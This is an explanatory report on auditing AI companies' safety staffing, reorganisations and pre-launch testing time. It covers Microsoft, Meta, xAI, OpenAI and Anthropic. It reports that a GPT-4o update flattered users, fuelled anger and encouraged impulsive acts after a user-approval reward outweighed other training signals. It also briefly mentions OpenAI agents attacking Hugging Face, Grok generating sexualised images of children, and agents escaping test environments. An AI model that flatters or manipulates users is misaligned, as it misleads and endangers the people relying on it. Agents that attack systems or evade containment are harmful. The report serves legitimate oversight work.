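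A pledge to give a safety team a share of a company's computing power can be checked only if it states which total the share is taken from and what period it covers. If a company promises a fifth of the computing power it has today and its total then grows fivefold, the company can keep its promise while the team's share falls to 4%. Monthly records of what the team requested, received and used are more informative than the headline percentage.

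### What 161 studies found about staffing

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* covers staffing much more broadly than any single company's figures. It reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies, published up to August 2025, in which researchers interviewed, surveyed or otherwise worked with people who build AI in industry. Wesley Hanwen Deng and eight colleagues wrote the review, and five of the nine are at Microsoft Research. The team started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases for more, and then followed citations until they found nothing new. The team says they read all 161 papers without using generative AI.

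More than 120 of the studies, about three-quarters, mention that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. The review counts papers that mention the problem, and one large employer's staff could appear in many of them, so the figure doesn't show that three-quarters of companies neglect the work. Most of the papers (106) used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two ran controlled experiments. About 80% included participants from the United States, and only nine included anyone from Asia. An auditor can't get a normal staffing ratio from these papers, but so many independent complaints are hard to attribute to one unhappy team.

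The review is more useful on which people are missing. Teams often lack designers, policy specialists and staff who work with users, and people in these jobs tend to have little security. Companies assign software engineers and data scientists to building the main model first, which leaves few for fairness tests. Senior managers who control hiring often give the main model priority for new posts too. The remaining staff take on work outside their formal roles to keep the work going, and several studies link this to burnout. A count of job titles would not show this extra work or how much the company depends on it.

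Startups are generally worse off. Crockett and colleagues found in 2021 that people in small businesses and startups understood why they should test their models for bias, but the pressure to survive left them little room to do it. Measuring safety staff as a share of all staff can make a small company look better covered than it is. One safety specialist in a startup of 20 makes up 5% of the staff, while 500 specialists in a company of 50,000 make up 1%. But the startup's specialist has to cover security, privacy and bias alone, and review stops when that person goes on holiday.

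Studies from 2024 and 2025 show signs of improvement. More companies have created dedicated responsible AI jobs, and work that used to depend on a few enthusiasts has become more routine. In early studies, some developers had discovered biases in their systems by accident, whereas Smith and colleagues (2025) found fairness specialists with their own established testing process. Some companies also consider good safety documentation when judging employees' performance. Practitioners still report that responsible AI has far fewer staff than core AI development. That gap could remain even if responsible AI teams have grown, because development started far ahead and may have grown too.

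Most of this evidence comes from older kinds of AI, such as loan-scoring systems. Deng and colleagues name OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind among the companies that researchers still need to study, because these companies may differ in pace and structure from established technology firms. Most of what outsiders know about staffing at these companies comes from news of reorganisations.

### Microsoft's ethics and society team

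Microsoft's ethics and society team peaked at about 30 people in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. A separate Office of Responsible AI wrote the company's rules. The ethics and society team showed product designers how to apply them and, one former employee said, created rules "in areas where there were none". By 2022 it was also looking for risks in Microsoft's use of OpenAI's models.

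In October 2022 Microsoft cut the team to about seven people and moved most of the others elsewhere in the company. Platformer obtained audio of a meeting at which John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, explained why. He said the chief executive and the chief technology officer were pressing very hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly, and that much of the team would have to move as a result. He declined an employee's request to reconsider. He also said the team wasn't going away but "evolving", with more of the work to be done inside the product teams.

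The remaining members struggled to carry out their plans with so few people. On a call with Montgomery on 6 March 2023, they learned that Microsoft was eliminating their team too. The company was laying off 10,000 people at the time.

Microsoft replied that over six years it had increased the number of people accountable for putting its AI principles into practice, both in its product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI. This may well be true, and it is compatible with the closure. But the same statement describes "all of us at Microsoft" as accountable, so the word could cover a full-time reviewer or a product manager who has completed a training course. Microsoft gave no figures for either group in the statement.

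This case is unusually well documented because the audio records an executive giving the reason to his own staff. The recording is strong evidence that pressure for speed caused the October transfers, but weaker evidence that this pressure caused the March closure, which the company-wide layoffs could also explain.

It is also unclear how much influence the team had at Microsoft before it lost its staff. In 2022 its researchers wrote a memo about Bing Image Creator, a text-to-image tool, warning that a prompt with little more than an artist's name could produce images almost impossible to tell from the artist's own. They suggested blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace for artists to sell their work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in several test countries. Microsoft says it did change the tool before launch to address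 the memo's concerns. If the employees are right, the team was already struggling to persuade Microsoft while it still had its staff.

### Meta's two teams and its automated reviews

Meta broke up two central teams in 14 months. The first, disbanded in September 2022, was Responsible Innovation, a group of engineers, ethicists and others who tried to spot long-term harm from Meta's products. Fortune (2022) linked the decision to cost cutting at a time of shrinking profits. According to GamesIndustry.biz's *Meta disbands Responsible Innovation team*, a Meta spokesperson said that it was better to have teams working on specific issues than one central team, and that the company expected most of the staff to stay in other positions. Both reasons could be true, and comparing the budgets before and after would show how much money the change saved.

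In November 2023 Meta split up its Responsible AI team. Most of the staff moved to the unit that builds generative AI and the rest to AI infrastructure, according to The Decoder's *Meta splits Responsible AI team between generative AI and AI infrastructure*. Spokesman Jon Carvill said they would continue to support responsible AI work across Meta and that the change would help the company "better scale to meet our future needs". TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team* noted that Meta had laid off some members of the team earlier that year. Comparing staff numbers from the day before the split and the day after would miss those layoffs.

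Meta made a larger change to how it reviews products in general. Staff used to assess almost every new feature by hand for risks to privacy, children and public debate, and had to approve it before it could reach users. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (2025) reported, based on internal documents, that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases receives an "instant decision" that lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team itself confirms before launch that it has met these requirements. People still review some projects by hand, such as those with new kinds of risk, but the product team decides whether to request that review.

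Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that experts still handled new and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. NPR's documents showed that the company was also considering automating decisions about AI safety, risks to young people, violent content and falsehoods. Decisions about products and data in the European Union were to stay with Meta's Irish headquarters.

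Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed NPR's account in a discussion reported by IAPP, the association for privacy professionals. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said. He said people write the rules in advance, such as how a product must delete data, and software applies them. Anything the software flags, or the rules don't cover, goes to a person. But he confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision.

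Much of the disagreement is about what counts as making a decision. If people have written a rule that clearly covers a feature, using software to apply it hands over little judgement. The risky step comes earlier, in recognising that a feature isn't routine, and for this the software relies on the product team's answers. Zvika Krieger, who ran Meta's Responsible Innovation team until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts, and that Meta doesn't primarily judge them on privacy. He said such self-assessments had in the past become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. NPR's account still describes a change in who decides, because the assessors used to approve each launch and in most cases no longer do.

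The job cuts followed in October 2025. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, told the risk division that automation meant "we don't need as many roles in some areas as we once did". Protti did not say how many jobs would be cut. A spokesperson said the cuts reflected the programme's maturity and would help Meta innovate faster while keeping high compliance standards.

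Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* put the job losses at more than 100 and said the affected teams seemed to be those responsible for complying with Meta's 2019 privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. The settlement requires independent audits every other year until 2039. The article's writer didn't know how many people worked in compliance at Meta, and without that number outsiders can't tell whether Meta cut a twentieth of the staff or half. CPO Magazine reported that the cuts also included staff responsible for AI safety.

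In March 2026 Meta described the finished system in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026). Protti wrote that Meta conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year and wants manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default". In most cases AI does a first pass, while experts check its accuracy and concentrate on new and important cases. Protti also wrote that experts used to spend hours gathering information and filling in standard forms before a review could begin.

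There is a good argument for automation at this scale, which is that a company could lose half its reviewers and still review its riskiest products better. Suppose 100 people share 30,000 reviews a year. Each person has 300, or more than one every working day, and nobody can think hard about a difficult product at that rate. If software takes over 90% of the cases, each person has 30 and can spend ten times as long on each one. If the company then lays off half of them, the remaining 50 have 60 each and can still spend five times as long on each hard case as they did before automation.

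All of this depends on the software sending the right cases to people. In the same example, software clears 27,000 launches a year. If it misses a serious risk in 1% of them, 270 risky launches go out without human review. These numbers are invented, but Meta could measure the real error rate by having experts review a random sample of cleared launches, without seeing the software's answer, and counting how often they would have demanded more. Meta says it audits the automated decisions, so it may already do something like this. A regulator should ask what the error rate is and who picks the sample.

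### xAI and the missing organisation chart

There is much less public evidence about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. By February 2026 it had lost half of its founders. Musk said some had left in a restructuring to "improve speed of execution". Former employees gave other reasons, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. One said many people had become disillusioned with the focus on sexual content in Grok, xAI's chatbot, and with the lack of safety standards. Another said, "There is zero safety whatsoever in the company," and claimed that Musk saw safety measures as censorship.

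The Decoder also noted that Grok had generated sexualised images of children, a grave failure regardless of how xAI organised its staff. But the employees were anonymous, and "zero safety" could mean either that xAI had no safety team or that everybody ignored the one it had. Musk's explanation addressed the departures but not the charge about safety. xAI could answer part of that charge with a dated list of who tests Grok before release and what each person does.

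### OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI has closed or reorganised several groups since 2024, and press accounts often add them up. The groups did rather different things.

| Group | When | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | May 2024 | OpenAI dissolved it after its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left |
| AGI Readiness | October 2024 | It closed when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned |
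| Mission Alignment | By February 2026 | OpenAI moved its seven employees to other teams |
| Safety teams generally | July 2026 | They began reporting to the new vice president of research and safety |
| Preparedness | End of July 2026 | The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it, which OpenAI denies |

According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, OpenAI created the Mission Alignment team in 2024 to promote the company's stated mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. That description doesn't mention testing models. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and later left the company. In July, TNW described the team as the successor to Superalignment, but a month later TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) counted three safety structures that OpenAI had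 taken apart and left Mission Alignment out. A count of closed safety teams therefore depends on what each writer includes. The end of Mission Alignment is weak evidence about launch review, and losing a group that tests models for dangerous abilities would matter far more.

OpenAI's Preparedness group assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophe and designed ways to contain them. According to the Financial Times, senior staff in existing teams took over separate areas of its work, such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI described the change as streamlining ahead of its planned stock market listing. The group's former head, Dylan Scandinaro, joined from Anthropic in February and now works on AI systems that improve themselves.

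OpenAI said on 18 August, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for its earlier report and said that, as it understood, the only change was that Scandinaro no longer led the team. TNW added the denial to its article, admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment first, and pointed out that the Financial Times hadn't withdrawn its report.

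As TNW noted, nobody disputes that senior staff now lead the separate areas. The two accounts differ on whether those leaders and their staff still form a team. OpenAI could settle most of this disagreement by showing who worked in Preparedness in June and who does the same work now. Knowing who combines the results would also help, because some dangers span more than one area. For example, a model that is moderately good at both hacking and biology might help someone break into a laboratory, and two specialists working separately could each judge the risk acceptable.

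TNW noted that OpenAI reportedly split up the team weeks after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face and shortly before it slowed work on Astra over the model's hacking ability. The slowdown is some evidence that OpenAI's process still worked after the change. But staff may have done the relevant tests while the old team existed, so a model that OpenAI began testing after July would provide better evidence.

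### Embedding or a separate team

Most of these reorganisations moved safety staff into the teams that build the systems, which is known as *embedding*. When OpenAI merged safety with research in July 2026, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions", according to TNW. The basic idea is sound, because someone who is present when engineers choose the training data can prevent a problem that a reviewer would find a week before launch, when it is harder to fix and everybody is tired. Embedded staff also know the system better and hear about problems that nobody writes down.

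A central team has weaknesses too. TNW's August article suggests that its warnings can be filed and then ignored, because the people who write the assessments don't work on the models. It says many security departments have moved specialists into engineering teams for this reason and considered it an improvement. A central team may also encourage engineers to think of safety as somebody else's problem. People who favour embedding sometimes say that safety should be everyone's job, and it is true that a few reviewers can't make up for hundreds of careless engineers.

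When safety is everyone's job, a regulator who asks who approved a particular test result may find that nobody did. Embedded reviewers may also be less independent. A reviewer who holds up a launch may be delaying the person who decides their bonus, and may have to work with the same colleagues the next morning. Critics of OpenAI's merger argued that a safety team inside research has less power to delay or block a product. Krieger's point about Meta applies here too, because people who don't specialise in safety will usually prioritise whatever their managers judge them on.

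Which side is right depends partly on the task. Finding problems early takes people close to the work, while deciding whether the remaining problems are acceptable takes someone who doesn't depend on the launch. A company can have both by placing specialists in product teams while a separate safety department hires them, pays them and decides their promotions. Deng and colleagues similarly recommend that companies build responsible AI work into ordinary development and launch gates, and give it dedicated staff, named responsibility and a route for raising concerns. There is no good public comparison of the two arrangements in frontier AI companies, so confident claims for either deserve some suspicion.

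### Telling a merger from a dissolution

A company can describe almost any closure as a merger, because somebody somewhere usually keeps doing part of the work. There are four signs that the function has survived the move:

- A named person has taken over the old team's duties, and the staff know who it is.
- The money, posts and computing power have moved with the work, and still appear in the next year's budget.
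- Whoever could hold up a launch before the change still can.
- The reviewers' managers are outside the product organisation and don't answer for launch dates or sales.

Microsoft's 2022 transfers and Meta's 2023 split both fail the last test for many of the staff involved, who moved into the organisations building the products. OpenAI's July 2026 merger does better. It put Amelia Glaese in charge of the safety teams and made Jain interim head of safety systems, so outsiders know whom to ask. The safety teams report to research, which is somewhat removed from sales, though research leaders also want their models released. Press accounts of these changes barely cover budgets or rights to delay a launch, so records of those are the first to request.

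The same tests are useful when a company adds people. Suppose it announces that it has moved 100 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The security engineers may do a great deal for safety, for instance by stopping agents from escaping a test environment. Reliability engineers mostly keep the service running, which may have little to do with preventing harm. There may be no one among the 100 who reviews launches, and some may be on loan for only a few months. The company deserves credit for the security work, but an auditor should not count the engineers as reviewers unless they do that job.

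The result can also depend on when an auditor checks. Microsoft's ethics and society team lasted about five months after Montgomery said it wasn't going away. An auditor who checked in October 2022 would have found a smaller team, a plausible explanation and most of the former members still employed. A safer method is to get the names of everyone who moved, wait six months, and ask each of them how much of the past week they spent on safety review.

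## Measuring the time review gets before a launch

A review team can keep all its staff and still achieve little if it gets the model only a few days before launch. A company can hide this without saying anything false. Suppose reviewers get an early version of a model on Monday 1 June and the version planned for release on Wednesday 17 June, and the company launches it on Monday 22 June. The company can say that testing took three weeks, but reviewers had only three working days with the version customers will use.

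### Which dates to collect

Developers save a model many times during training, and each saved version is a *checkpoint*. The checkpoint that matters for review is the one the company intends to release, set up as customers will get it. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests whether AI models could help somebody cause a biological disaster, asks developers for a version as close as possible to the release version, including its tools, reasoning settings and safeguards. It also asks for a version without safety filters, to find out what the model could do if somebody got around them.

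A company may reply that the earlier checkpoint was almost the same model, and it may be right. To check, an auditor also needs a list of the tests and the checkpoint each one ran on. If reviewers ran 34 of 40 tests on an early checkpoint and six on the final one, the auditor needs to know what changed in between. If the company changed how the model refuses dangerous requests, reviewers need to rerun the refusal tests, but an earlier test of its chemistry knowledge may still be valid.

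Unless somebody records model versions, people can argue about them for months afterwards. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that the developer file a hash with an auditor. The hash would be a short fingerprint computed from the model's exact weights (the numbers that training produces). For a fixed period after that, perhaps 10 calendar days at first and up to 90 later, the company could use the checkpoint internally only for safety testing. A company can adopt the hash without the waiting period. If reviewers write it on every test result, anyone can check later whether the company released the model it tested. A mismatch shows only that something changed, and the change may be trivial.

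The last date to find is the day the company chose its launch date. The earliest evidence of that choice may be a venue booking, a contract with a partner or an invitation. If the company chose the date before review began, which is normal, the auditor should check whether any previous launch was delayed because reviewers needed more time. A company that moves the date when tests run late is treating it as a target. If no date has ever moved, reviewers have probably learned not to ask for more time.

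SecureBio discloses how long it had access and which configurations it tested. If the access or testing was insufficient, it also states how this likely affected its judgement of the risk. Internal reviewers could keep a similar record in a few lines: the hours they asked for, the hours they got and the tests they dropped. Writing this down during the review takes five minutes, and the details are almost impossible to reconstruct a year later.

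### What happens when launches come faster

A simple queue shows why review can go from comfortable to hopeless without anyone cutting it. The numbers here are an illustration and don't describe any company. Suppose one board reviews launches in the order they arrive. Launches turn up at random, some reviews take much longer than others, and the board can clear 10 a week on average. In the standard model of such a queue, the mean time from submission to decision is

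mean time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

With 8 submissions a week, a launch takes on average 1/(10 − 8) weeks, or half a week, to clear. With 9.5 submissions, it takes 1/(10 − 9.5) weeks, or two weeks. Submissions rise by less than a fifth, but the mean time quadruples, even though the board works as fast as before.

Nearly all of the extra time is waiting, since a review takes a tenth of a week on average in both cases. At 8 arrivals a week, the board has a fifth of its time free, so it can catch up within days when four launches arrive on the same morning. At 9.5, it has a twentieth free, and each bunch of launches is still in the queue when the next bunch arrives. If arrivals reach 10 a week, the backlog has no stable level and tends to keep growing.

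By the same arithmetic, a modest increase in staff can greatly shorten reviews at an overloaded board. Raising capacity by 15%, from 10 to 11.5 reviews a week, brings the mean time back down to half a week when 9.5 arrive each week. A finance director who looks only at average workload would think the board was busy but coping, and might refuse the extra posts.

All this assumes that launches wait for review. If launch dates can't move, reviewers have to spend less time on each launch. A team with 400 staff hours a week can spend 50 hours on each launch if there are 8 that week, but only 25 if there are 16. An auditor who measured only the days between submission and decision would see no change.

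The loss is also uneven, because some of the work is hard to shorten. If the standard automated tests take 15 staff hours to set up and check for every launch, a 50-hour review leaves 35 hours for people to probe the system by hand. A 25-hour review leaves only 10. Halving the total time therefore cuts manual probing by more than two-thirds, and reviewers rely on manual probing to find problems for which nobody has written a test.

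In practice, review teams delay a few launches and review the rest less thoroughly. Launches also differ in size, so hours per launch need to be weighted by difficulty, as staff numbers do.

### How ethics staff describe their deadlines

*Minimum Viable Ethics* draws on interviews with 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. One of its authors conducted the interviews between February and July 2023, and each lasted 30 to 60 minutes. All the interviewees were in the United States, and most were engineers or product and project managers. Five of the companies had at least 80,000 employees. The study left out legal and policy staff to focus on the people closest to the products.

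One product manager's team tried to track when product teams planned to release their systems, but the product teams sometimes kept the dates secret. Ethics staff who don't know the release date can't tell whether there is time for a slow fix, and they can't bargain over what the product team must finish before release.

An applied scientist described losing time for a different reason. Product teams hadn't given the ethics staff access to a version that matched what customers used, so the only effective way to audit the product was to write custom programs that scraped data from it. Writing those programs takes time that could go to testing. Only one interviewee described each problem, so the study can't show how common either is.

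The same scientist had a generous three months before a major launch, but was told that "it doesn't matter what you find or what you think". That company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures. Three months of review with no prospect of changing the launch is worth less than a week with the right to delay it, so the time figures need to be read alongside reviewers' decision rights.

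Several interviewees said that they worked only on the highest priorities, which in practice meant the clearest risks to the company's reputation or legal position. Some who worked on generative AI said that the company had already known about problems that dominated the news after a release, but hadn't made them a priority. Late review also changed which remedies people suggested. One interviewee found that product teams nearly always thought about responsible AI at the very end, so the interviewee concentrated on fixes that were still possible then, which usually ruled out collecting better training data. Another company introduced a list of blocked terms before public demonstrations of new products, and the list broke other systems.

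Some interviewees didn't want longer reviews, because they thought a company has to see how people use a new product and can't foresee every harm by waiting. The study also didn't include product managers outside ethics work, who might have described months of requests with no clear end. It suggests a useful way to test whether review time changes anything. A company that measures bias automatically can count how often somebody approves an update that exceeds the acceptable level.

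### Testing times at OpenAI, 2023 to 2025

More is publicly known about testing times at OpenAI than at other AI companies, mostly because its staff talked to reporters. GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months of testing, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which summarises a Financial Times report.

GPT-4o followed in May 2024 and was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework. Testers compressed the evaluations into one week, according to a Washington Post article that the Sun Journal republished. Three people familiar with the matter said safety staff felt pressure to rush to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began.

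A member of the preparedness team, speaking for it anonymously, gave a fuller account. The team saw in April that time would be short and agreed a fallback with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team held rehearsals for weeks and booked human testers in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results. The team member said a week was enough to complete the tests but called the timing "squeezed". Afterwards, the member said, the team's reaction was "Let's not do it again."

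OpenAI spokeswoman Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners" and had held back some multimedia features for further safety work. She also said OpenAI had committed to allowing more time in future.

The one-week figure is reliable because the critics and the preparedness team both gave it, though they disagree about whether a week was enough. The fallback was a sensible precaution, and it made the fixed date less dangerous than the party invitation suggests. But it protected the public only from problems that would show up within the week, and it left the advisory group to judge a scorecard in a hurry. Many employees expected the model to pass, and the article gives no evidence that they were wrong. They complained that OpenAI had treated the new procedure as an afterthought.

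In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers now had days to evaluate OpenAI's reasoning model o3. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* says that testers sometimes had less than a week and quotes a current tester as saying, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less." Both this article and Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) relay the Financial Times report, so they add no independent evidence.

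The report also described two changes in what OpenAI tested. The first concerned *fine-tuning*, or giving a model extra training on a particular subject. A tester can fine-tune a model on biology to find out how dangerous it would be if someone else did the same. This takes special data, computing power and outside experts, and according to the Financial Times, OpenAI had done it only with older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini, for example, gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o and none for newer models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later said he was glad of the company's revised framework overall, but that it had quietly dropped an earlier promise to run such tests.

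The second change was that OpenAI tested checkpoints and then continued to develop them. A former technical employee called this bad practice, and OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. An outsider can't verify that without a list of which tests were run on which version.

OpenAI also pointed to the automation described earlier. A spokesperson told Obsolete, a newsletter about the business and politics of AI, that OpenAI's safety practices "continue to be really rigorous" and that it wasn't very fair to describe testing as reduced. Automation could account for much of the drop from six months to a few days. The press accounts don't include staff hours for either period, and part of GPT-4's six months may have gone on work that OpenAI needed to do only once. But automation explains the missing fine-tuning tests less well, since those need experts and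 custom data. We would expect a company working to a fixed launch date to skip slow tests.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about a day.

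A longer account followed, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which is unusually frank about the review. The update had gone through several kinds of check:

- Automated tests of ability and behaviour, which generally looked good.
- Safety tests that could block a launch, mostly concerned with harm by malicious users.
- Hands-on sessions with experienced staff, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks".
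- An A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version so that OpenAI could compare their reactions with those of other users. They seemed to like it.

Some of the expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while and was researching related problems, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. The company then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few people's impressions. It launched the update, and later called this "the wrong call".

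The developer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the testers. That is easier to see in hindsight, because testers must often feel that something is slightly off, and a company that stopped every time would release very little. But OpenAI could have delayed the update while somebody found out what the testers had noticed. The account mentions only a choice between launching the update and withholding it.

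More days of the same tests wouldn't have caught the model's flattery, because the tests didn't measure it and the users in the A/B test enjoyed it. Extra time would have helped only if OpenAI had used it to build a new test for what made the testers uneasy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* puts more weight on staffing, pointing out that OpenAI had substantially reduced its safety workforce in the year before the update. This may have contributed, but by OpenAI's account, testers did raise a doubt and managers overruled them.

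OpenAI promised to treat behaviour such as deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. It added sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned, in some cases, an earlier trial with volunteers. It also concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". OpenAI had expected this update to be subtle and hadn't announced it in advance. An auditor should therefore count launches from the release log, since a count based on press releases would have missed it.

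### Late and missing safety reports

Developers commonly publish a system card with a major model, and the card's date is a rough public clue to how much time review had. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card, and told TechCrunch that the model wouldn't get a separate one because it was "not a frontier model". Obsolete pointed out that OpenAI had also released Deep Research, a web-searching tool, weeks before publishing its safety report, which described Deep Research as a frontier model.

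Google was also late with its safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which many people considered the most capable model on the market. By mid-April 2025 it still hadn't published the report. Fortune reported that the delay broke voluntary commitments Google had made to the White House and at an AI summit in Seoul.

A company that hasn't published a report by the launch may still have finished its tests, since a report takes time to write and may come out a month later. Until it does, nobody outside the company can tell whether the tests were run. Once the report is out, the dates of the tests are more useful than the publication date. If most of the tests finished after the launch, the company decided to launch without their results.

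OpenAI's explanation that GPT-4.1 wasn't a "frontier" model is reasonable if the model was less capable than others already on sale, because repeating a full review would have taken time from riskier launches. It also matters who decides that a model isn't "frontier", and whether they decide before or after seeing the launch schedule. Like Google's description of Bard as an experiment, the label can be used to justify less review.

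### Testing time in 2026

OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, an outside evaluator, five business days with GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit, but then got only four business days, or six calendar days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluators, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, five times what SecureBio got.

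Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. He expects the problem to get worse. This figure and SecureBio's both come from organisations that would like more access, though SecureBio's is specific enough for OpenAI to correct if it is wrong.

We can't infer from an outside evaluator's four days how long OpenAI's own staff had. OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra in the summer of 2026 and moved part of the review earlier. OpenAI's safety overview for Astra describes an alignment evaluation, a test of whether the model behaves as its developers intend, that could block the model even from internal use. Testing at that stage is valuable because no launch date is close. The record should list it separately, since the model may keep changing between internal use and release.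 David Robinson criticised the pace of launches when he left OpenAI's safety staff, so at least one well-placed insider thought the company was still going too fast.

In the proposal, annawang also suggests that the waiting period should perhaps grow as models improve, because problems with memory, long tasks and large groups of agents are harder to bring out in a short period. If an agent's task takes a full day, a tester with four days can run it four times in a row. Running a thousand copies at once produces more data, but the tester still has only three chances to look at the results and try something different.

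The table collects the reported figures. They measure different things, so the fall from six months to four days is not a trend line.

| Model | Reported time | Source and reply |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 | Six months | Financial Times, as summarised by The Decoder |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | One week for the preparedness tests | Staff and a preparedness representative, in the Sun Journal; OpenAI says it cut no corners |
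| o3, April 2025 | Days, and sometimes less than a week | Financial Times, as relayed by City AM; OpenAI points to automation |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Four business days for one outside evaluator | SecureBio's disclosure, reported by NPR |

### Why effort moves towards the launch

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, a 1991 paper by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, presents a model that explains how a company can neglect safety even if its staff care about it. In the model, an employee divides limited effort between tasks. The employer can measure some of the results, such as revenue or whether a product shipped on time, but can barely measure others, such as an accident that didn't happen. If pay depends on the measurable results, employees put more effort into those tasks and less into the rest.

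Suppose a product manager has one spare day before a launch. She values a day of extra safety tests at $400 and a day of work on new features at $300, so on a fixed salary she runs the tests. The company then offers a $200 bonus for finishing the features on time. The features are now worth $500 to her, so she drops the tests, though she cares about safety as much as before.

In the model, an employer may do better with weak bonuses or none, even for work that is easy to measure, if bonuses would pull people away from important work that is hard to measure. Holmström and Milgrom also show that separating easily measured and hard-to-measure tasks into different jobs can help. This supports the case for a separate safety department.

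The result depends on the two tasks competing for the same effort. Some safety work also improves the product, and the ethics staff in *Minimum Viable Ethics* constantly used this overlap, describing ethics as product quality or as a way to avoid lawsuits because product teams already had reasons to care about both. This worked less well when ethics and product goals conflicted. One interviewee said that if fairness work carries no legal risk and hurts the product, "there's just virtually no way to get that work on the road today". Another complained that ethics arguments can't compete with a promise to add 20% to a team's main target by the end of the quarter.

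The study recommends putting ethics goals into product teams' official targets. The 1991 model partly supports this, but it also predicts problems if the target measures those goals poorly. For example, a team with a target for completed reviews may choose quick reviews to meet it.

Something similar happened with the GPT-4o update, although OpenAI was training a model, not paying a person. It added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User approval, which was easy to count, gained influence at the expense of qualities that were harder to count, first in training and then in the decision to launch.

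None of this proves that AI companies pay people to rush. An auditor can find out by reading the bonus criteria for whoever sets launch dates and asking whether anyone has ever lost pay because a product shipped too early. People can also feel pressure to rush without bonuses. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, said in Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* that without hard constraints it is easy to "do motivated reasoning" and cut testing a little short to keep up with competitors.

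### Competition written into policy

Some companies have gone further and made competition an official reason to relax a safety requirement. In October 2024, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to delaying the release of any model that came close to certain dangerous abilities, such as significantly helping someone build a biological weapon, until it had contained the risk. This was the kind of hard constraint Hobbhahn had in mind, at least where the policy had defined its thresholds.

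The February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy dropped the pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the chance to do safety research on leading models. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and risk reports.

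Anthropic has a serious case for the exception. One company's pause does little good if a rival releases an equally dangerous model the next month, and admitting the exception in advance is more honest than giving the public false comfort with a pledge that management would have broken under pressure. But the exception is likely to apply when the race is tightest, which is when reviewers most need a rule they can cite. The old wording required a reviewer to show only that the safeguards were inadequate, whereas management can now accept that they are and still go ahead because the company's lead is too small. The size of a lead is a matter of judgement, and the people judging it want to launch. An auditor should ask for the written assessment of the lead and check who wrote it and whether it predates the decision to continue.

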